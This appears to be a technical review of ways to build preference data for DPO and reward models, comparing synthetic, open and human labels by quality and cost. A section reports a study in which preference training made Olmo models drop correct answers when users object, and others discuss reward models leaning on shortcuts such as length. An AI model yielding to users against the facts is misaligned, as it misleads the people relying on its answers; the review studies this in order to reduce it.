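In one example, the user wants several ways to say "thank you for your help". The chosen response has varied phrasings and scores 9 for A and 10 for B. The rejected response has five near-duplicates and scores 5 for A and 9 for B. ΔA is 4, ΔB is 1 and the ratio is 1. The ratio can still be misleading, because it is also 1 when ΔA and ΔB are both 4, even if all the extra quality comes from better organization.

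Wang and colleagues compared CAPS with HelpSteer3 on IFBench, which tests how well models follow exact instructions. The CAPS pairs in this table all use criteria drawn from the same 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. The loose score allows small departures such as an extra opening line.

| Pairs used for DPO | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from HelpSteer3 | 30.33 | 35.00 |
| 10,000 from HelpSteer3 | 31.33 | 36.67 |
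| 3,000 from CAPS | 30.33 | 35.33 |
| 6,500 from CAPS | 32.33 | 37.00 |
| 10,000 from CAPS | 32.00 | 37.33 |
| 13,000 from CAPS | 32.33 | 37.00 |

On the strict score, 3,000 CAPS pairs matched 5,000 original ones and 6,500 beat 10,000, but adding CAPS pairs beyond that improved the score by almost nothing. The strict scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 300, so the 6,500 CAPS pairs beat the 10,000 original ones by only three prompts. With 10,000 pairs each, the difference is two prompts. Because the differences are so small and each result comes from a single training run, this is weak evidence that CAPS needs less data.

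The differences are larger when the full datasets are used. Training Qwen3 8B on 20,000 CAPS pairs gave a score of 35.00 on IFBench, compared with 32.33 for 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. On a creative writing test, CAPS raised the score from 59.00 to 74.53, while HelpSteer3 left it almost unchanged at 58.96. But newer models, including one with 235 billion parameters, wrote the CAPS responses, and a model rather than people judged them.

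To rule out the stronger generators as the cause, Wang and colleagues used SFT to train the same base model on answers from two strong models. Its IFBench score fell from 25.67 to 24.33 with one and 23.33 with the other. This doesn't rule the generators out, because the Olmo 3 team found that responses can hurt a model in SFT and still help it in DPO.

A better test selects pairs from the same pool of responses in different ways. The second score is from PLawBench, a test of practical legal work in Chinese. The criteria for it came from Chinese statutes.

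| How the pairs were selected | IFBench, strict | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| At random | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| By overall quality | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| By the criterion | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| By both, with the CAPS filters | 35.00 | 47.89 |

With the same generators, the full method scored 3.3 and 5.4 points higher than selection by overall quality, which is the best evidence in the paper that the criterion itself helps. But every row used prompts written for the criteria, so the table can't show what targeted prompts add.

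Law is also where general data did worst. On MSLR, a test of legal reasoning, 6,158 pairs built from statutes raised Qwen3 8B's score from 55.58 to 61.62, while 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs lowered it to 45.03. In medicine, about 2,000 targeted pairs scored about the same as the 35,000 general ones (45.30 and 45.19).

The gains from CAPS did not consistently shrink with a stronger base model. On IFBench, the gain rose from 9.3 points with Qwen3 8B to 10.7 with Qwen3 14B, while on PLawBench it fell from 6.6 to 4.9.

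### Deciding the label first

CAPS generates responses and then judges them. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order when making data for reward models. A model writes one response, and the system decides whether the second should be better or worse. The model then sees the first response and a list of qualities, such as accuracy and coverage, picks a few, and writes a second response that differs in those respects.

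In one example, the prompt is a Reddit post about a couple whose car broke down. The better summary mentions that they had already called a breakdown service, and the worse one leaves this out. A final check by a judge model removes about a quarter of the pairs.

This order makes wrong labels less likely, but the second response may no longer look like one that a model would write normally. Shen and colleagues measure this by the ratio

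p(second response | prompt, first response, label, instructions) / p(second response | prompt)

A value closer to 1 means the synthetic pairs more closely resemble ordinary pairs with correct labels. The table compares RMBoost with the usual method, in which a model judges two finished responses. PaLM 2-L generated the synthetic data for both methods. The scores are accuracies on held-out pairs from each dataset.

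| Reward model | Training data | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1 | original pairs | 63.67 | 79.69 | 74.61 |
| Gemini Nano-1 | with judged synthetic pairs | 61.33 | 76.17 | 73.83 |
| Gemini Nano-1 | with RMBoost pairs | 67.97 | 90.23 | 77.34 |
| Gemini Nano-2 | original pairs | 67.58 | 92.97 | 80.47 |
| Gemini Nano-2 | with judged synthetic pairs | 65.23 | 89.06 | 79.69 |
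| Gemini Nano-2 | with RMBoost pairs | 68.36 | 94.14 | 82.81 |

Adding judged pairs lowered accuracy in all six cases, while adding RMBoost pairs raised it. Cleaner labels and more specific contrasts are both likely causes of this difference, which neither a stronger generator nor the mere addition of synthetic data can explain. When the researchers replaced the list of qualities with a general request for a good or bad response, Nano-1's accuracy on QA Feedback fell to 63.67, the same as with the original pairs alone.

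The larger reward model, Nano-2, gained less on every dataset, although it had little room to improve on UltraFeedback. The main comparison has no run that adds the same number of original pairs instead, so it can't show whether synthetic pairs are better than more original ones.

### Changing one quality at a time

Counterfactual pairs are meant to differ in only one quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method in which a model lists the qualities that matter for a question, then rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

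Crome also trains the reward model to ignore misleading features such as length. It pairs two responses with an unrelated question and trains the model to give each a 50% chance of being preferred. For example, two explanations of vaccines are equally useless as answers to a question about train times. If the reward model still prefers the longer one, it is relying on length. The method doesn't require a list of misleading features in advance.

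Before training, Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. Srivastava and colleagues report that average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The new pairs are added to the original ones, and the filter favours hard cases, so these figures alone do not show how much the single-quality rewrites contribute.

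### Synthetic data without a text generator

Two other methods create preference pairs without using a language model to write responses. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create new pairs from a model's internal representations. They start with 1,000 preference pairs and use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to turn each response into a long list of numbers. They then train a small network to compress and rebuild these lists. Adding a little random noise to a compressed list before rebuilding it produces a slightly different list, which keeps the original label. Finally, they train a small scoring network on the old and new pairs together.

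Tao and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the label is likely to survive:

new reward difference ≥ original difference − (noise term) − (rebuilding error)

The noise term grows with the amount of noise and with the square root of the number of compressed dimensions. Pairs with a wide quality gap can therefore tolerate more noise.

In the test, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a separate reward model scored the chosen response. On HH-RLHF, increasing the data eightfold with generated internal representations raised the score from 1.43 to 2.20. An equal increase with generated text gave 1.73 with the same small scoring network and 1.93 with the whole model trained. Generating the representations was also 18 times faster than generating text.

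This is a fair comparison with an equal amount of general synthetic data, but the method doesn't target any skill. Its labels come from the original pairs, so better labels can't explain the gain. The added variation probably keeps the scoring network from overfitting the 1,000 original pairs. That is useful when data is scarce, but the method can't teach a reward model the policy's formatting rules unless the original pairs cover them.

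In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) make preference data from ordinary web pages about mathematics. They cut each passage in two and use the first part as the prompt. The real continuation is the chosen response, and continuations from other passages in the same training batch are the rejected ones. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without a judge. A penalty on large scores keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident.

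The negatives, or wrong continuations, need to be hard to tell from the correct one. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only between sentences, the peak gain on the mathematics part of *RewardBench 2* was 4.6 points. Allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence raised it to 16.1 points. They suggest that allowing these cuts leaves more passages from the same page in a batch, which makes the wrong continuations more plausible.

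After 11 million tokens of this text, a reward model built on the pretrained-only Llama 3.2 3B had gained up to 16.1 points on mathematics, 5.4 on safety, 7.4 on other skills and 7.7 overall. These gains are measured against the same model before any reward training, when its scoring layer was random. Its overall score reached only 36.2, on a test where random guessing gives 25% on most questions. The gains outside mathematics may come from the scoring layer learning to use what the base model had already learned, and almost any reward training might have the same effect. The main experiments compare two sets of mathematical text but include no comparison set of equal size on other subjects.

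A similar problem affects the results for policies. Reinforcement learning with a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B and trained on web text raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's MATH score from 26.8% to 42.0%. With the untrained version of that reward model, the score still reached 39.9%, so training on the web text accounts for about 2 of the 15 points gained.

### Separating targeting, generator and labels

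None of these comparisons separates all three explanations. Doing so takes a set of training runs in which each one changes independently:

| Factor | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | general prompts and contrasts | prompts and contrasts for the weak skill |
| Generator | the model behind the existing data | a stronger model |
| Labels | a weak judge | a strong judge |

Two options each for targeting, generator and labels make eight datasets. All eight have the same number of pairs and the same number of distinct prompts, and each replaces the same part of the general mix. The base model and training recipe stay fixed. To estimate the effect of targeting, the team subtracts the average result of the four general datasets from that of the four targeted ones. It estimates the effects of the generator and the labels the same way.

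With four seeds per dataset, this takes 32 runs. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.25 points, not counting the uncertainty from the test's prompts. A smaller version starts with the general data and changes the generator, then the judge, then the targeting. It needs only 16 runs, but its standard errors are twice as large, and it can miss combinations that matter. For example, targeted prompts may help only if the judge is good enough to label them.

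In the formatting example, a program can label the targeted pairs but not the general ones. All eight datasets should therefore use model judges. A ninth dataset, in which the program labels the same targeted responses, would show how much exact labels add. A tenth could keep the targeted prompts but select pairs by overall quality, to separate the value of the prompts from the value of the contrast between responses.

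### Limits of the generator and judge

Synthetic pairs can only teach distinctions that the generator can produce and the judge can recognize. When Shen and colleagues generated the RMBoost pairs with GPT-3.5, Nano-1's accuracy on QA Feedback was 63.28%, slightly below the 63.67% from the original data alone, but with GPT-4 it was 66.02%. In all 12 of their comparisons across four reward models, RMBoost pairs alone gave lower accuracy than the original pairs alone, partly because the test pairs came from the same sources as the original data. In a pilot study, mixing seven synthetic pairs with every original one also lowered accuracy.

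The limit is less strict for a policy trained with DPO because, under the delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve by training on responses no better than its own. But a person or model still has to identify the better response in each pair. This can be hard with legal responses, which may read equally well but rest on different laws. In the CAPS experiment, training on randomly selected pairs of legal responses lowered the model's PLawBench score by almost eight points.

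CAPS also uses the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for both of its scores, so one weakness in that model can affect both. Wang and colleagues replaced the overall-quality judge with three other models on a sample of 50 pairs. The replacements reversed the preference in only 2% to 8% of cases, which is reassuring, although all four models could share an error.

A generator can also leave shortcuts in the text. In the formatting example, every rejected response might contain commas while no chosen response does. The policy could then learn to avoid commas everywhere. To prevent this, the team can reuse both responses with a second prompt that asks for at least three commas. The response with commas is then the chosen one, so commas alone no longer predict the label. The final test should include ordinary prompts to check that the policy still uses commas when no rule forbids them.

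*DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to look for such shortcuts in reward models. It rewrites the chosen response neutrally, with plainer formatting or a different tone but the same content, then measures how much the response's score margin over the rejected one changes and whether the preference flips. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a test that plants a shortcut by inserting small blue diamonds into pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and uses ties to teach the model to ignore the symbol.

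Improving the target skill can also make a model worse at other skills. When the Tülu 3 team combined its two sets of formatting pairs, it got its best IFEval score but a slightly lower average. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each field and tested it only on that field's benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the legal pairs made the model worse at conversation or code.

### Sycophancy after Olmo 3's preference stage

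Some losses are hard to predict because the data seems unrelated to them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models had answered correctly and 11 objections such as "Are you sure?", and measured the share of answers that changed from right to wrong.

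For the non-reasoning Olmo 3 7B model, this rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO, and about the same after reinforcement learning. The DPO data had three parts: 125,000 pairs with Qwen3 32B's responses chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, 125,000 pairs from a varied pool of models with GPT-4.1 as judge, and 10,000 pairs with longer conversations.

| Training | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% |
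| DPO on all three parts | 31.6% |
| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen3 pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% |
| DPO on Tülu 3's own judged pairs | 7.0% |
| DPO on new Qwen3 pairs for the same prompts | 27.0% |

The Qwen3 pairs had the largest effect, although the paper's main text gives their rate as 35% instead of 38.1%. The judged pairs also raised the rate, but much less. Blank and colleagues did not train a model on the longer conversations alone. They searched those conversations for users correcting a fact and found only 11 cases, none of which rewarded false agreement. In the Tülu 3 results, the prompts and the base model were the same, so the new responses must have caused the rise.

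Reversing the labels also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions, from 57.7% to 39.3%, so it does not fix the problem. Accuracy fell partly because many of the model's answers no longer contained a readable choice.

The proposed explanation follows from the DPO loss. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

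ln( p_chosen model(response) / p_rejected model(response) )

DPO therefore rewards whatever the first model does more often than the second, including habits that never appear in the training prompts. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 13.6% of the time, about 22 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which did so 0.6% of the time. Across different pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

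Larger models often have higher sycophancy rates, so the correlation could reflect a difference in ability. Comparing OLMo 2 7B with OLMo 2 32B helps separate sycophancy from ability, because the smaller model was more sycophantic. Choosing the smaller model's responses raised the sycophancy rate to 17.9%, while choosing the larger model's left it at 11.9%.

Inspecting the pairs would not have revealed the sycophancy problem. According to a model judge, about 6% of chosen responses agreed with a view the user had expressed, as did about 6% of rejected responses. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to sycophancy did not reduce it.

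Sycophancy also grew with the amount of data. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 Qwen3 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. A team that keeps adding such pairs for a small benchmark gain may get a larger increase in sycophancy.

The test covers only one form of sycophancy, in trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo model already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, and DPO made no real difference. DPO mainly made the model more likely to give in when the user objected without offering another answer.

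Blank and colleagues suggest using generators with similar sycophancy rates, or a judge that selects responses from a large pool of models. A team making formatting pairs could also have the same model write both responses, which removes the difference between generators. The team should still test for sycophancy after training, since Olmo 3's judged pairs raised the sycophancy rate even though they came from many models.

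## What a fixed budget buys: open, human and synthetic data

A team that has found a weak skill in its model can add more open preference pairs, clean the pairs it has, generate synthetic ones, or pay people for new labels. Comparing these options at an equal number of pairs is misleading, because a human label can cost 100 times as much as a synthetic one. It makes more sense to compare them at equal total cost, which requires counting all the costs.

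### What each kind of data costs

Open data is free to download, but the team still has to check it and train on it, and poor pairs dilute better ones. Training a small model is cheap. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 examples an hour with a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, which is less than 0.02 cents per example. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 0.03 cents per example for DPO on an 8B model. At 0.03 cents, one run on 800,000 open pairs costs $240. Both teams used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Full training, a larger model or repeated runs would cost more.

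New human labels cost far more. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) assume $1.30 per pair, based on dividing the crowdworker costs of an Anthropic data collection project, at least $60,000, by its number of samples. Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.67 per preference label on a Google annotation service.

These prices leave out the work of finding annotators, writing instructions and managing the project. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 a smaller one. The vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. The responses should come from a model close to the one in training, so data that a team can't use promptly may lose its value.

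Synthetic pairs cost money to generate and to judge. Banerjee and colleagues had a judge model vote 32 times on every pair, and judging made up about 99% of the total cost.

| What the money pays for | Cost per pair | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO training run, 8B model with LoRA | up to $0.0003 | Wang and colleagues |
| One preference label from GPT-4o | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
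| A synthetic helpfulness pair with 32 votes | $0.0102 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| A synthetic summarization pair with 32 votes | $0.0194 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| A human label on an existing pair | $0.10 to $0.70 | Liu and colleagues |
| A new human pair | $1.30 (assumed) | Banerjee and colleagues |

Using a single judge vote per synthetic pair would cut the cost from about 1 cent to 0.05 cents. The label would usually be the same, since on average 92% of the judge's votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority.

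### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

Banerjee and colleagues trained the base versions of Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two tasks, helpfulness and summarization. They sampled existing human datasets rather than hiring new annotators, and set the sample sizes by the assumed price. For synthetic data, the Tülu 3 8B SFT model wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Qwen3 32B judged them.

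Each model went through SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the pairs, with LoRA in both stages. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. Human data was also tested at $13,000. A budget of $1,000 could buy 769 human pairs, about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs or about 52,000 synthetic summarization pairs.

The score was a win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which another judge model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. Every result is an average over two seeds.

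On helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. The win rate then levelled off for Llama and Qwen and fell for Olmo, from 0.876 to 0.794 at $1,000. With human pairs from HelpSteer3, all three models stayed close to their starting point at budgets up to $1,000. With 10,000 human pairs, which cost $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

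Human data never performed best at equal cost. A budget of $100 buys about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs, while 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000. At that size, the human pairs did better than the synthetic ones for Llama and Qwen, so each human pair was worth more, but not enough to justify costing about 130 times as much.

On summarization, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first $100 of spending. The human pairs came from TL;DR, OpenAI's 2020 set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Even with 10,000 human pairs, all three models performed worse than they did at their best with synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 0.59 with human data and 0.72 with synthetic data.

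The abstract describes the budget at which human data catches up on helpfulness as "roughly two orders of magnitude larger", but the tested budgets support a looser estimate. Synthetic data reached high win rates at $200 to $400, and $13,000 is 33 to 65 times as much. There was no HelpSteer3 run between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well before $13,000, and the true ratio could be below ten.

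### A capable base model that got worse before it got better

Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training, with a win rate of 0.41, while Olmo and Llama started near zero. Training on a small amount of human data halved Qwen's win rate.

| Human pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 153 | $200 | 0.23 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 307 | $400 | 0.21 |
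| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

A team that stopped at $1,000 would have concluded that these human labels were harmful, and would have needed about $7,800 to get back to where it started. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. SFT on summaries by much older models may add to the damage, although the later recovery suggests this isn't the whole cause. Banerjee and colleagues report results only after both SFT and DPO, so it is unclear which stage did the harm.

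### Reddit votes, mixed data and a cheap warning sign

The human datasets differed a lot in quality. Models trained on SHP, whose labels come from Reddit votes, had lower win rates than before training in all three families. Banerjee and colleagues tried to fix this by using only four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair per post, and keeping only pairs in which one comment scored more than twice as high as the other. These steps did not close the gap with HelpSteer3. Results for HH-RLHF fell between those for SHP and HelpSteer3, even though the helpfulness test used prompts from the same collection as HH-RLHF.

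Commenters get votes for being funny or visible as well as helpful, and SFT on their comments teaches the model to write like them. Reward models don't imitate responses, which may explain why SHP did so badly here but gave a better reward model than HH-RLHF in the experiments by Pukdee and colleagues.

When 95% to 99% of the budget went to human data and the rest to synthetic data, the average result almost never beat the better of the two sources alone. With $13,000 to spend on helpfulness, a 95% share buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, while a 99% share buys 9,900 and about 12,700. Llama's summarization win rate was between 0.52 and 0.56 with every mix, below its best result from either source alone.

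This experiment combined the two sets of pairs in only one way, by training on both in the same run. A team can also use a few human labels to correct a much larger set of model labels, as Liu and colleagues did with open data.

Banerjee and colleagues also found a warning sign of overtraining, a rise in the share of responses that stop mid-sentence. As win rates fell, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% for Olmo on helpfulness at $1,000, and from 1.6% to 8.1% for Llama on summarization. Measuring it requires a fixed set of prompts but no judge. This check doesn't work for models trained on TL;DR, because many of those summaries have no final full stop. A sharp rise is a good reason to run a full evaluation, but a flat rate doesn't prove that more training is safe.

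### How far the price comparison applies

The synthetic data imitated general datasets, with helpfulness conversations that followed the format of HH-RLHF and posts and summaries that followed TL;DR. The experiment therefore compares general synthetic data with general human data and doesn't test pairs made to target a measured weakness. The early plateau may apply only to general pairs from one small generator. A stronger generator, or prompts aimed at a skill the model lacks, could raise the plateau.

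The benefit of the first $100 of synthetic data also depends on the starting model. That data includes thousands of example responses for SFT, which teach a pretrained-only model to act as an assistant. An instruction-tuned model has already learned this, so the first $100 would probably improve it less.

The human and synthetic sets differ in their responses as well as their labellers. The TL;DR summaries date from 2020, while a 2024 model wrote the synthetic ones, so part of the gap on summarization may come from the age of the responses. Isolating the value of human judgment would require people and a model to label the same responses.

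The test may also favour synthetic data because model judges both labelled the synthetic pairs and scored the results. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, gpt-oss-20b agreed with two authors 72% and 76% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, the two authors agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The instructions for judging summaries also strongly favoured brevity, and models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on TL;DR. But brevity alone did not guarantee a better score, since the mixed model wrote even shorter summaries and still did worse.

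The result also depends on the assumed price of human data. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair, which changed little. At $0.67, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $6,700. At $0.10, the lowest price that Liu and colleagues report, they would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic set. At that budget, human data would do better on helpfulness for two of the three models but still do worse on summarization.

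What leading labs do also suggests that human data has value that these tests don't measure. According to Lambert, academic studies find that synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data, but leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

### Spending less on synthetic labels

Synthetic data can also be expensive. Geng and colleagues put the cost of Tülu 3's GPT-4o labels at about $10,000, or nearly 4 cents for each of its 271,000 prompts. Their own preference pairs, generated by two small models, matched Tülu 3's results without a judge and with about 6% of the computing for generation.

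At the prices Banerjee and colleagues used, generating a helpfulness pair without judging it costs about 0.015 cents, so $1,000 would buy several million. A team would be limited by how useful the pairs are long before it ran out of money. In the tests by Curci and colleagues, pairs of this kind made some base models worse.

### Sending only the difficult pairs to people

A team doesn't have to choose between human and model labels for the whole dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let a model label everything and send people only the pairs that it probably got wrong. The method works as follows:

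1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and sorts the pairs by how strongly its scores support the label.
3. It flips the labels that the scores contradict most strongly, and asks people to label the next group of doubtful pairs.
4. It trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs whose labels the scores clearly support.
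5. It repeats this several times on a quarter of the data, then uses the last reward model to label the full dataset.

Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 3B with DPO after SFT and measured how often its responses beat the SFT model's. The two rows with some human labels have the same number of them, 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
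| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with doubtful pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At $1.30 each, human labels for all 161,000 HH-RLHF pairs would cost about $209,000, and labels for 6% of them about $12,600.

The human labels in this experiment were simulated, however. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels and flipped the 20% to 25% that it disagreed with. The corrected labels therefore follow patterns that a reward model can easily learn, which favors a method that uses a reward model to find errors. The gain would probably be smaller with real annotators.

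Selecting pairs can also create a bias that the full dataset doesn't have. Suppose a judge model overrates the longer response by 10 points on half of the pairs and underrates it by 10 points on the other half. The errors cancel out across all pairs, but not across a subset drawn mostly from the first half.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take this into account when choosing pairs for a judge to label. They model the judge's preference as the human preference plus a bias, and estimate both together. With one measure of quality and one of bias, the information about human preferences is

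useful information = h + a − c²/d

Here h is the information from trusted human labels, a is what the judge's labels would add if the judge had no bias, d is their information about the bias, and c measures how far the two overlap. If the better response is always longer by an amount that matches its advantage in quality, the judge's votes could reflect either quality or length. Then a, c and d are equal, the last two terms cancel, and the judge's labels add nothing. If length is unrelated to quality, c is zero and the judge's labels add the full a. A team should therefore prefer pairs that differ in quality but not in the features that bias the judge.

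In tests on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges and 15 budgets, this method's correction for overlap lowered the average loss from choosing a worse policy by 29.1%. Du and colleagues calculated the policies from simple reward models instead of training language models. Their method also has to learn the judge's bias from earlier labels, and errors in that estimate can eliminate the advantage.

Work on other labelling tasks can help decide how much of the data people should label, though it doesn't concern preference pairs. On a task of rating the political bias of news articles, *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) reports that using a single model saved 8% or 14% of the cost of expert labels, depending on the model, while sending each article to the more suitable of the two saved about 42%. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends measuring the model's error rate first. If a model labels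 85% of a sample correctly, a system that found every error would send the other 15% to people. Because no system does, the paper adds a buffer of 10%, which nearly removed the loss in accuracy on four of six datasets.

Human time is also more useful on questions of judgment than on mathematics and code, provided that annotators can agree. Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. On subjective pairs, language models alone matched the checked labels 63% of the time, people alone 76%, and the two together 84%. The team discarded a pair when an annotator could not tell which response was better.

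### Dividing money between SFT and preference data

The same budget may also need to cover SFT examples. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models on four tasks with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. Below about 1,000 examples, using only SFT data worked best. With larger budgets, a larger share of preference pairs usually worked best. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% for SFT.

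Skipping SFT hurt performance, especially in mathematics. Pretrained-only models often answered with a single number, and DPO alone didn't teach them to write out their steps in the required format. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO raised results on analytical tests by 15% to 20%.

Using GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 per SFT example and $0.0011 per preference label. After some initial SFT, preference data remained the better purchase across different relative prices, unless SFT examples were much cheaper. A team that starts with an instruction-tuned model already has that initial SFT, so it can usually spend most of its new money on preference pairs.

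Wang and colleagues tested how exact the split has to be by trying five splits on Llama and Qwen models. They counted a split as acceptable if it kept at least 90% of the best score. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, acceptable splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. They also tested whether a split chosen using a small model works for a larger one. The middle of the small model's acceptable range gave the larger model at least 95% of its best score in 94.3% of cases.

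That success rate is less impressive than it looks because the target range is wide. If the best score is 60, keeping 95% of it allows a loss of three points, more than many of the gains from better preference data. Small models are good enough to avoid a bad split but not to choose between two similar datasets. Results below 5,000 examples were also noisy, and all the training data came from the same tasks as the tests.

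Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a related choice between paying for correct answers and paying for comparisons of AI-generated ones. They treat it as a missing-data problem and prove that their estimator approaches the best possible precision as the dataset grows. Their theory is about estimating properties of the data, so it doesn't directly show how to split a budget for training a chatbot.

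### A rule for choosing what to buy

All these results depend on the task, the base model and current prices, so a team should measure its own options. It can buy a small and a larger amount of each kind of data, train on both, and calculate

gain per dollar = (score with larger set − score with smaller set) / (cost of larger set − cost of smaller set)

It then spends on the option with the highest value, measures again, and switches when another option becomes better. If every curve flattens steadily, this leads to the best division of the budget, where the last dollar spent on each option brings the same gain and moving money between them can't help.

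In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the team has $20,000 and the policy that obeys all the formatting rules on 60% of prompts. The team spends $500 and then another $500 on each option, adding the result to its existing 50,000 pairs.

| Option (invented numbers) | What $500 buys | Gain from first $500 | Gain from second $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More open data | 25,000 checked pairs | 0.3 points | 0.0 points |
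| Curation | new labels for 25,000 existing pairs | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Targeted synthesis | 25,000 new pairs | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Human labels | 385 new pairs | −0.2 points | 0.3 points |

The data for the pilots costs $4,000. The pilots also need 36 training runs, four seeds for each of the eight datasets and for the original mix, which cost about $1,000 at $30 or less per run. A program checks the answers, so the team can afford to test on 10,000 prompts. If two models differ on a tenth of the prompts, the standard error of a gain is about 0.3 points. The team therefore can't use the pilots to rank open data against human labels, but targeted synthesis is clearly the best first purchase.

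The targeted pairs from the pilot bring the score to 66%, and another $1,000 of them adds 1.5 points. The team then adds the corrected labels from the curation pilot, which it has already paid for. These labels gained 2.0 points alone but add only 1.2 now, because both kinds of data fix some of the same errors, so the team has to measure each option again on top of what it has already bought. Another $1,000 of curation adds 0.7 points, and another $1,000 of targeted pairs adds 0.4, which is hardly more than noise. The score is now 69.8%, and $12,000 is left.

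Human labels are the difficult case because they may bring little gain at first and more later. The team bought only 769 pairs in the pilot. Human data also did little at that size in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, but it brought large gains at 10,000 pairs. Always buying the option with the best current gain would miss these later gains. The team could spend $3,000 on about 2,300 human pairs, chosen from cases where model judges disagree, and continue only if the score rises by at least a point. This test could still mislead, since Qwen's summaries were worse after 3,000 pairs than at the start.

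Human labels are unlikely to be worth the risk for formatting rules, which a program can check, and the team would do better to spend the $12,000 on another weak skill. The larger human pilot makes more sense for tone or legal advice, where model judges are less reliable. Either way, the final pilots should use the base model the team intends to release, because the same preference pairs can help one model and harm another.
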